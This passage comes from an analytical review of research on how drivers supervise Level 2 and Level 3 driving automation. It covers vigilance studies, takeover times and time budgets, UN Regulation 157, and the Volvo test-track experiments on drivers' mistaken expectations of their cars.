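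Over four weeks, drivers let the reminder come more often but answered it sooner. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of first reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth. They also looked away from the road more and did more unrelated things in the seconds around each alert, according to IIHS. Drivers varied widely, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out. Mueller's team coded behaviour only from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it, so their figures do not show what share of all driving time people spent looking away.

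Some of the change happens without any learning. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, an MIT study of 16 Tesla owners, compared behaviour before, during and after Autopilot use. Drivers glanced down and towards the centre screen more often immediately after switching the system on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

Drivers do better in the newest road data. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. Users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, contributed many of the recordings. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, and studied 6,206 others. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system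 switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how each car registers a touch on the pedal. Still, the result suggests that most of these drivers were watching well enough to step in on their own.

Drivers also caught silent failures, which is their main job at Level 2. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers, and in 323 the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on the video but absent, late or wrong in the recorded signals, so the driver had noticed a vehicle that the system apparently had not detected correctly.

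Some drivers acted late, and may have noticed late. In 40% of the fast-closing cases, after the driver took over, the time left before a collision at current speeds fell below two seconds. Wang and Zhou chose these cases because they were dangerous, so the 40% does not describe takeovers in general. A larger problem is that every clip contains a takeover, so the collection would leave out any driver who never noticed the hazard and was lucky.

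### The case that drivers stay vigilant

The best-known evidence against this pessimism has the same difficulty. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) argues from MIT's road data that Tesla drivers maintain "functional vigilance", the ability to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to let the car drive. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a confusing junction is functionally vigilant even if they look at their phone on the straight road before it. This is reasonable to measure, since supervision is supposed to prevent accidents and watching the road is only a means to that.

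The team examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", which could have ended badly if nobody had acted. Several people judged each one until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time, and in every case they decided the driver had. Rei's *MIT Study*, a breakdown posted on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly smaller total, with drivers anticipating the problem in 90.6% of cases, responding promptly in 4.5%, and responding late in none. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other".

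Taken at face value, this result means that the true miss rate is almost certainly below 0.04%, far below the rates in the simulator. If drivers missed one situation in 2,900, the chance of finding no misses among 8,729 independent cases would be only about 5%.

The sampling method undermines the calculation. Fridman's team started from disengagements, but a driver who fails to notice a hazard has no reason to disengage. A missed hazard could therefore enter the sample only if it led to a late takeover or a crash, and the data contained no crashes. The study shows that when drivers took over, they did so in good time, but not how often they failed to take over when they should have.

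The figures also show that Autopilot at that time was not a system that rarely failed. Drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them with Autopilot on, and met a tricky situation about once every 13 Autopilot miles, or several times an hour on the motorway. Not all of these were system failures, but drivers had constant practice in stepping in. Fridman and colleagues suggest that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped to keep its users alert. If so, their result is weak evidence of how alert drivers would be with a later version that needs help once a month.

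The participants were not typical either. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes owners whom the researchers followed for more than a year in their own cars, and people who borrowed a car for a month. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer, an open critic of both Tesla and Fridman, reports that the owners were recruited through flyers, social networks and online forums, including one for Tesla enthusiasts. The borrowers had passed a check of their driving and criminal records and had received more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Niedermeyer suspects that some owners drove well for the cameras because they wanted Autopilot to look good. He has no direct evidence of that, but his points about recruitment, screening and training are hard to dismiss, and Fridman's team acknowledged that the owners were unusually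 keen on technology and included no teenagers. Niedermeyer also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent.

Other researchers at MIT later used the same programme to study where drivers looked. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off while in no particular danger. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) summarises the group's findings. Glances away from the road tended to be longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, especially glances down and towards the centre screen. The average glance was 0.3 seconds longer, and the proportion lasting more than two seconds was 425% higher. At 110 km/h a car travels about 60 metres in two seconds.

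The glance data are compatible with Fridman's result, because the two measure different things. A driver can look away for longer and still look back in time for a junction or roadworks visible from far off. The high share of anticipated situations suggests that most of Fridman's cases were like this. Long glances are more dangerous when a failure comes without warning, as when the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary lorry. Such failures are rare, and a driver's record with roadworks is a poor predictor of how that driver would respond to one.

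### When a more reliable system is no safer

The question in the heading has no single answer, because the harm depends on two quantities at once. Let *f* be the number of failures per mile that need the driver, and *m* the chance that the driver misses one or notices it too late. The number of unhandled failures per mile, *U*, is then:

*U* = *f* × *m*

Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of the failures. Then *U*, the rate of unhandled failures, is one in 100,000 miles. The maker then improves the software so that it fails only once every 10,000 miles. If the driver stays as alert as before, *U* falls to one in a million miles. But if long stretches of faultless driving lead the driver to relax and miss 10% of failures, *U* is back at one in 100,000 miles, and the tenfold improvement in the software has not made the car any safer. The figures here and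 in the table are invented.

| The system fails once every | The driver misses | A failure goes unhandled once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1% | 1,000,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 10% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 30% | about 33,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 100% | 100,000 miles |

A tenfold gain in reliability makes the car safer if the driver's miss rate rises less than tenfold, and more dangerous if it rises more. The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so sufficiently reliable software eventually makes up for an inattentive driver. In the last row, a system that fails once in 100,000 miles with a sleeping driver is no worse than the system in the first row with an excellent one. The dangerous range is in between, where the car is reliable enough that people stop watching but still needs them to watch.

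A modest decline in detection can push a driver across the line, because a small fall in hazards caught may be a large rise in hazards missed. If a driver at first catches 90 hazards in 100 (a hypothetical figure) and then catches 30% fewer, as in Greenlee's first experiment, the catches drop to 63 and the misses rise from 10 to 37, nearly four times as many. The formula also treats all failures as equally harmful, but as software improves, the remaining failures may be the strange ones, which are harder to notice and to survive.

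Nobody can yet use studies like those described here to place a real system on either side of the line, because they were too small to measure *m*. At one failure per 10,000 miles, Mueller's Tesla drivers would have met about one failure in total. For its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lent cars to 120 people for four weeks each and recorded 70,384 miles with both steering and speed control active. At the same failure rate, drivers would have met about seven failures over those miles, and if they missed 10% of failures, they would probably have missed one or none.

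To settle the matter, researchers would need to count unhandled failures in successive versions of the same system, on similar roads and with similar drivers. If the count per mile fell as the software improved, reliability would be rising faster than attention was falling. Failures that nobody noticed are hard to find. Researchers would have to search recordings of ordinary supervised driving, including the miles without a takeover, for moments when the car misread the road and only luck prevented harm. They could also stage failures on a closed track, comparing drivers who have used a system for a week with drivers who have used it for a year. This would measure *m* directly, but people on a test track tend to expect something to happen.

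Car makers already have enough miles for the first method. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its requests for exemptions from European vehicle rules, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2025. At one unhandled failure per 100,000 miles, that distance would include about 20,000 such failures, plenty for comparing one version with the next. Tesla instead compares supervised driving with manual driving and reports 74 to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking. That figure measures the driver and the system together, so it could come from an attentive driver with mediocre software or an inattentive driver with very good software, and the two cases would need different remedies.

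## Can people take back control in time?

In minute 25 of the earlier trip, a Level 3 driver who has been reading a book hears a takeover request and looks up at a crash scene. Heikoop and colleagues doubted that such a driver could take back control after long use of the system. Other researchers have timed several thousand people taking back control, mostly in simulators and after short spells of automation. On average, they acted within about three seconds, but some took many times longer. A driver can also turn the wheel or press the brake without having understood what is happening on the road.

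### The steps of a takeover

The driver in minute 25 has to do seven things, some of them at the same time.

| Step | In minute 25 | What an experiment can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears the chime while reading | When the eyes leave the book |
| Put down the other task | Drops the book, moves hands and feet to the controls | When the hands reach the wheel |
| Look | Finds the queue ahead, then checks the mirrors | When the eyes reach the road and the mirrors |
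| Understand | Works out that the officer, and not the lane markings, now directs the traffic | Nothing directly, only answers to questions and patterns of eye movement |
| Decide | Chooses to brake and follow the van in front | Nothing directly |
| Act | Presses the brake and turns the wheel | Takeover time |
| Stabilise the car | Slows down, merges and settles behind the van | Hardest braking, sharpest steering, nearest approach to a collision |

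Takeover time is the time from the request to take over until the driver's first deliberate control of the car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers stop timing at different points. Some stop when the driver takes hold of the wheel or presses a button to drive manually. Others wait for the first real steering or braking, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10%.

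The choice of when to stop timing matters because drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. Two of the studies in the review found that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Drivers need longer to understand a crash scene than an empty road, and timing that stops when their hands reach the wheel misses most of that difference. Even the later stopping point doesn't prove that the driver understood the situation, because someone startled by the chime may brake hard before looking in the mirror, and the experiment will record a short takeover time.

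### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments on automation at Level 2 and above, with 4,556 participants. The experiments provided 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Results near the two ends of that range come from very different tasks. In one experiment, people had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and people took 19.8 seconds. Zhang's team borrow a distinction from older research on braking between how quickly a driver can respond and how quickly the driver sees a reason to. Given time, people look in the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a longer time does not by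 itself mean that a driver is less able.

The same distinction matters when interpreting the best-known figures on slow takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, noticed that most experiments used emergencies, although drivers will more often take over for something routine, such as a planned motorway exit. They had 26 people drive with an automated system that asked them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. On one drive the participants monitored the system, and on another they read a newspaper. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 700 metres in 25.7 seconds.

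Drivers who were reading a newspaper took longer to take back control, and their times varied more. But these drivers had no reason to hurry, so the 25.7 seconds is how long a willing driver may take to respond to a non-urgent request, not how long the same driver would need in an emergency. This is only partly reassuring for designers, because a driver who has learned that most requests are routine may treat an urgent one the same way.

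The time budget is the time from the request to the moment the driver must be in control. People mostly act sooner when the budget is short, even if the situation is frightening. The review by Liang and colleagues lists six experiments that report the mean takeover time for each budget tested. The last column below is the budget minus the mean takeover time, which is the time left after the driver's first action.

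| Speed | Budgets tried (seconds) | Mean takeover times | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.9, 4.1 |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.7, 5.2 |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.3, 5.2 |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 3.0, 5.6, 7.4 |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.9, 4.0, 7.5, 11.9 |

In the last row, the time budget grew fivefold, from 3 to 15 seconds, but takeover time grew by only half, or about one second. Drivers with the longer budget therefore had eleven more seconds after they began to act. So a longer budget mainly gives people more time after that point to understand the traffic and steady the car.

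These experiments can't show how much time is enough. Researchers have often used seven seconds, but the review cites work in which drivers given that long still had poor awareness of the road. Across eleven experiments, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one, so they could not have found a point where extra time stops helping. In one experiment that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, the researchers judged 10 acceptable. Liang and colleagues suggest that very long budgets make the outcome slightly worse again, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. They have not fitted this idea to data, and offer it for others to test.

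### What slows a takeover down

Zhang's team estimated the effect of each circumstance both by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment and by fitting a statistical model to all 520 averages at once. The model's starting point is a common case, an urgent Level 3 takeover by a driver who is looking at a fixed screen and hears the request. Its estimate for that case is 2.15 seconds.

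| Circumstance | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 s longer | 0.56 s longer |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s longer | 0.20 s longer |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s longer\* | 0.43 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer\* | not in the model |
| A longer budget, or low instead of high urgency | 1.35 s longer | 1.28 s longer |
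| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter | not in the model |

An asterisk marks a figure that rests on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone or book is the clearest problem. The two methods' estimates of its effect differ by more than a factor of two, but both are well above the effect of just looking at a screen. In related work, members of the same team found that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. The driver with a book in the example is therefore in one of the worse positions that Level 3 permits.

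Drowsiness is harder to measure. The figure for closed eyes comes from people who shut their eyes at an experimenter's request, not from people fighting sleep after an hour on the motorway. Most experimenters did not record how drowsy their participants were, so Zhang's team could not include drowsiness in the model.

Drivers take back control more slowly in traffic because they have more to look at before acting. In one experiment that the Delft review cites, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers slowed by about as much. Across all the studies in the collection, Zhang's team found no consistent effect of age, even when studies compared people around 20 with people around 70. Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, but they may make up for it by driving more cautiously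 or getting less absorbed in the other task.

People also respond about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so most of the data from those experiments come from participants who had just practised. These data may understate response times in a car that rarely issues a request, where the first one may come months after the owner read the manual.

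### A fast takeover can be a bad one

When drivers have little time to take over, they react quickly but drive poorly. In several experiments in Zhang's collection, people under time pressure braked or swerved violently. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, because people hurry most when something is about to go wrong.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to separate the speed of a takeover from its quality. They put 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft, on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Each driver did nine takeovers, with three densities of traffic and three versions of a memory task that involved tracking a blue box on a screen. Each time, the request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash in its lane, and the driver had to change lanes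 to avoid it.

After each takeover, the drivers rated their awareness of the situation, how demanding the task had been and how capable they had felt. The researchers subtracted demand from capability to get spare capacity. This is Fuller's *C* minus *D*, and the questionnaire gave both ratings the common unit that his model lacks. The researchers added measurements of eye movement, then tested how well a machine-learning model could predict aspects of each takeover.

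Awareness better predicted how fast drivers reacted, especially their reflexes, while spare capacity better predicted how well the takeover went, judged by both the drivers' own opinions and the car's path. This supports treating speed and quality separately. The evidence about causes is weaker because the drivers answered the questions after the event, and someone who has just had a narrow escape is likely to report having felt less capable.

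A further analysis by the Delft team, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), used the same number of drivers and the same nine scenarios. It found that with seven seconds available, denser traffic made takeovers worse on every measure, with drivers braking harder, steering more sharply, coming closer to a collision and feeling less safe. The memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but had no clear effect on braking or steering. Traffic at the moment of takeover may therefore matter more than what the driver was thinking about before.

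The same analysis concludes that takeovers go best when five to six seconds remain after the driver's first action. But the time budget was always seven seconds, so drivers had five to six seconds left only if they acted within one or two. People who react that fast may be better drivers, or may already have had the road in view, and either could explain the better takeovers. To show that the remaining time itself helps, a study would have to vary the time budget and keep reaction time constant.

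Road data from Level 2 systems show that the danger can keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou also tracked time to collision, the time left before the car would hit the vehicle ahead at current speeds. In 2,031 of their takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. About half of the conflicts took more than two seconds to resolve, and about a quarter took more than five.

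Much of this is physics, because a car that has just begun to brake is still travelling faster than the one in front, so the gap keeps shrinking for a while. But most of these drivers had been supervising the system. A Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a book will need the same time to brake, plus time to identify the hazard.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 is the international rule for approving automated lane keeping systems, the kind of Level 3 motorway system that Bazilinskyy and colleagues imitated in Dutch traffic jams. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The regulation sets out what must happen before and after the takeover request, or transition demand:

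- For a planned event, such as the exit in minute 36, the system must issue the demand early enough to bring the car to a stop before the event if the driver never responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as the crash scene in minute 25, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.
- While it waits, the system keeps driving. It may slow down, and it must make the warning more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
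- If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand, except after a severe failure of the system or the car, when it may begin at once.
- During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. In the basic version of the rule it stops in its own lane. The driver can still take over until it has stopped.

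The ten-second wait is stricter than SAE International's "several seconds". Mercedes-Benz also gave drivers ten seconds in its Level 3 system.

The distance needed grows quickly with speed. A car at 60 km/h covers about 170 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand for a planned exit about 200 metres ahead. At 130 km/h the total is about 520 metres. That is easy for an exit on a map but much harder for a crash scene, which the car may not detect from half a kilometre away. If it detects the scene later than that, the remaining distance is too short for the full ten-second wait and a gentle stop, so the system must brake earlier or harder by itself.

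This is quite different from the Delft simulator, where the car would have driven into the obstacle if nobody had acted. A system approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help. If the system works, a driver who responds too late ends up in a stationary car on a motorway with its hazard lights on. Other drivers may run into it, especially at higher speeds or in the dark, but a collision is no longer the expected result. Simulator crash rates therefore can't be applied to these systems.

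The stop does not help a driver who takes over too soon. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers hard enough switches the system off, and then has to deal with the crash scene alone. As a partial safeguard, if the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the regulation requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for instance by checking that the driver's eyes are mainly on the road or mirrors. Of the seven steps, this check confirms that the driver is looking, but not that the driver understands the situation.

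Cars on sale may give much less warning than ten seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations that their steering could not handle. The cars alerted the driver about half a second before leaving the lane. A warning that late is defensible, if at all, only at Level 2, because a Level 3 driver who was reading would not look up in time.

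### Why an average takeover time misleads

That paper also treats an average as a safe minimum. It cites 2.72 seconds, the mean of means from Zhang's collection, as "the minimum time required" for a driver to regain control safely. Many takeovers take longer, and a system that allowed only 2.72 seconds would give those drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, not the typical one.

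Takeover times are skewed to the right. No one can respond in less than a fraction of a second, but there is no upper limit, so the slow responses stretch out in a long tail. A lognormal distribution has this shape: the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. If the takeover times of a group of drivers are lognormal, the share who exceed a budget of *B* seconds is:

share too late = 1 − Φ((ln *B* − μ) / σ)

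Here μ is the logarithm of the median takeover time, σ describes how widely the times spread, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value.

In an invented example with σ = 0.5 and *B* = 10 seconds, if the median driver takes 3 seconds, then (ln 10 − ln 3) / 0.5 is about 2.4, and about 0.8% of takeovers come too late. If the median is 6 seconds, the same calculation gives about 1.0, and about 15% come too late. Doubling the median makes late takeovers nearly twenty times as common, even though the median is still well inside the budget. The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

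| Budget | Too late if the median is 3 s | Too late if the median is 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 4.5% | 38% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 15% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 3.3% |
| 20 s | less than 0.01% | 0.8% |

With this spread, the time budget has to be about 3.2 times the median takeover time for only one takeover in a hundred to come too late. If a driver receives 450 requests a year, roughly two per working day, the car will stop automatically about four times a year if 0.8% of takeovers are late, and about 70 times if 15% are. Few owners would put up with 70 stops a year for long.

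The value of σ is an assumption, but published data give it some support. Ten of the studies in Zhang's collection reported only medians, and the team estimated the means by multiplying these by 1.123, a factor taken from 14 studies that reported both. In a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), so a ratio of 1.123 gives a σ of about 0.48. This check is rough because 14 studies are few and the drivers within each study faced the same situation. On real roads, some drivers will be holding a phone and others will have an empty lane in front of them, which widens the spread. With a median of 3 seconds and σ = 0.8, nearly 7% of drivers would take more than ten seconds, instead of 1%.

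Pooling different drivers also hides the problem. Suppose half of all takeovers come from drivers with empty hands, with a median of 3 seconds, and half from drivers who are reading, with a median of 6 seconds (σ = 0.5 again). The overall median is about 4.2 seconds, which looks comfortable, but 8% of all takeovers exceed ten seconds, and drivers who are reading account for about 95% of those. This is the practical reason to adapt time budgets to the driver.

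The formula does not account for drivers who never respond, such as those who have fallen asleep or had a stroke. No realistic time budget will help them, and the automatic stop exists for these cases. How many there are depends on how drivers behave over months of use, which cannot be predicted from a curve fitted to simulator data.

### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all the times quoted here come from simulators. Only 5 of Zhang's 129 experiments used a real car. The participants had agreed to take part in a study of takeovers, so they expected one. Zhang's team found that people who could anticipate the request from the situation responded about half a second sooner, although few studies tested this. In some experiments, a few participants never responded, and the experimenters left these most important cases out of the averages.

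Takeover tests often use very short spells of automation. In the Delft experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after each drive began, and participants had already had a practice session and been told to take over immediately. That is hardly long enough for a person to stop paying attention to the road, let alone come to trust the system, whereas the driver in minute 25 has had twenty minutes to do both. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, De Winter, Stanton and Eisma made this criticism in 2021, arguing that takeover tests end before people can become tired, bored or complacent.

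People may also be slower in a simulator than in a car, because nothing can hurt them. Simulator times may therefore be too short or too long, and adding a fixed number of seconds can't correct them. Zhang's team trust the direction of an effect more than its size. If holding a phone slows people in a simulator, it probably slows them on the road too, though perhaps by more or less than a second.

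Data from real cars do not settle the matter either. The Delft review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of only 1.14 seconds by the reviewers' calculation. These figures come from trials of prototype self-driving cars, with trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The drivers had no other activity to stop and already knew much of what was happening on the road. That is a simpler explanation for the difference from Zhang's 2.72 seconds than the one Liang and colleagues draw, that simulators and real cars give different results. The test drivers' times are weak evidence of how quickly a private owner would take over at Level 3.

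A person's readiness to take over also changes from day to day, which a single test session misses. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) tracked volunteers for a week with a wristband and four short surveys a day, then tested 38 people in a simulator that issued takeover requests, as a Level 3 car would. Takeover times differed depending on whether people were doing nothing else, doing a memory task or talking on the phone. In the surveys, only about 15% of the variation in how well people said they had slept came from lasting differences between them. The rest came from night-to-night differences or noise in the ratings. Someone who passes a takeover test after a good night's sleep may therefore respond quite differently after a bad one.

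All the takeovers in that study happened during one visit of about an hour, so the week of data describes the participants, not their experience with automation. To find out what repeated use does, researchers would have to give people a Level 3 car for months, let them read or work in it, and send occasional, unpredictable takeover requests. Drivers might get better at taking over with practice, or they might stop expecting to have to.

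## Do drivers keep the knowledge and skill a takeover needs?

A driver who looks up in time must still know what the car is about to do and be able to do the rest of the driving by hand. Heikoop and colleagues expected long use of automation to weaken both this knowledge and this skill. But either can fail without the other, and a driver can form a wrong belief about the car in half an hour, while a well-practised skill may last for years.

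### What drivers believe about the car

A mental model is a person's idea of what a system does, what it can't do and how it will behave next. Level 2 drivers rely on theirs to decide when to step in.

A driver approaching the strip of tyre in minute 15 of the earlier trip could misjudge the automation in three ways. The first is mode confusion, which means acting on a wrong belief about which functions the automation is performing. For example, the lane centring may have just switched itself off, but the driver missed the chime and thinks the car is still steering. The second is a faulty mental model, as when a driver knows that the steering is on but wrongly thinks the car detects all debris. The third is overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Even a driver who has read that the car misses debris may still expect it to cope this time.

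Wilson and colleagues observed mode confusion in an on-road study of Level 2 cars, in which some participants believed the automation was driving when it was not. The experts at the workshop run by Calvert and Zgonnikov also said that some drivers do not know which mode their car is in.

The controls can add to the problem. Tesla drivers switched off the automated steering when they pressed slightly too hard on the steering wheel to satisfy the attention check. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found this very hard to avoid. A driver who doesn't notice the change won't know that they have to steer.

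Drivers can also misread what the system is doing even when they know it is on. A Tesla owner had stopped paying attention during a long motorway drive. When the car signalled and began to move towards an exit, he thought it was making an error and switched the system off. He then looked at the map and saw that it was his exit.

### Thirty minutes without a mistake

The best-known experiments on wrong expectations come from Volvo. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on 106 of the company's employees, none of whom worked on driving automation or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself round a test track, following a robot-controlled car at about 70 km/h. After thirty minutes the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle in the lane about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.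 Drivers could also have seen the obstacle briefly from a bend 14 seconds before they reached it.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole route but asked them to supervise it anyway. During the drive, eleven people looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, and only one person had started to steer before it braked.

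In the other two experiments the car did not brake. Victor's team also gave drivers fuller instructions and added reminders to watch the road. Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Experiment | Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
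| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle. The reminders improved attention, and nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But some drivers looked at the obstacle and still did nothing or acted too late. In the groups with the hands-on rule, seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on the wheel.

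Most people in the third experiment had taken a half-hour classroom course between one day and two weeks earlier (six took it on the day). They learned that the car does not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer round them. Surprisingly, 16 of the 60 still hit the obstacle. Eleven of those said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and one recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it.

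### How smooth driving misleads

Drivers who crashed told the researchers that they had trusted the car because it had driven so well. It had kept its lane, held a steady distance and braked behind the car in front. One said that it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

That was true, but it was no evidence about obstacles. Suppose a driver is considering two possibilities. Under A, the car follows the lane and the vehicle ahead, and also brakes for stationary objects. Under B, it does everything except brake for stationary objects. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a faultless drive, *F*:

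P(A | *F*) / P(B | *F*) = P(A) / P(B) × P(*F* | A) / P(*F* | B)

If the road is clear for thirty minutes, a faultless drive is expected under both A and B, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A driver who believed B after the classroom training should still have believed it half an hour later.

People may judge an automated car as they would another driver. Someone who drives smoothly for half an hour will almost certainly stop for a parked car, because both abilities come from the same competent person. In an automated car, keeping the lane and recognising a bag on the road can depend on different parts of the system, so the car can do one very well and the other not at all.

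Victor's team draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain keeps predicting what will happen and works to reduce its errors. *Great expectations*, by Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, applies this theory to driving. On this account, a car that makes no mistakes gives the driver no prediction errors to learn from. Victor's team accept that nobody had yet tested whether this explains their results. Some drivers may instead have failed to notice the obstacle while facing it. Seven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had not seen it, or were unsure whether they had, before the car in front swerved.

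A single failure may not correct the belief. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. They may have regained their trust by then, or learned only that the car drifts, which again is little evidence of how it handles obstacles.

### How far to trust the 28%

The experiments are strong evidence that watching the road is not enough, but much weaker evidence of how often real drivers would crash. With 76 people, the margin of error alone allows a crash rate of about 19% to 39%. The drivers were also on an empty track with two test leaders in the car, and some who hit the bag reasoned that a controlled test was unlikely to be dangerous. Two of the five said they had decided not to intervene.

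The results also do not prove that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel is useless. Nine of 30 people crashed with the rule and seven of 30 without it. With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a 16-percentage-point drop in the crash rate to a 29-point rise.

Looking away still played a part. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers who crashed also rated their trust in the car higher, at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings afterwards, which makes the link with trust less clear, because drivers who had not intervened before a crash had a reason to say that they trusted the car.

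The most serious gap is that nobody drove the same route manually. Three seconds is not long, and some people might have hit the bag in an ordinary car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, includes this comparison. When a hazard developed, people using the Level 2 system first braked or steered significantly later than people driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Their first look at the hazard was not consistently delayed. So automation seems to slow the step between seeing and acting, as Victor's team argued, although the simulator study doesn't show whether the drivers were waiting for the car to respond.

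### What Tesla owners understood

Half an hour on a test track gives drivers little experience with automation. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, who had driven with Autopilot for more than two years on average. The Delft-led team held the interviews online between February and June 2022, and each took about 78 minutes. Most of the users also had Full Self-Driving Beta, then a test version for city streets. The table shows how many people raised each theme.

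| Theme, for Autopilot | People out of 103 |
|---|---|
| Less mental and physical work | 73 |
| Use on roads it was not designed for | 48 |
| More awareness of the surroundings | 47 |
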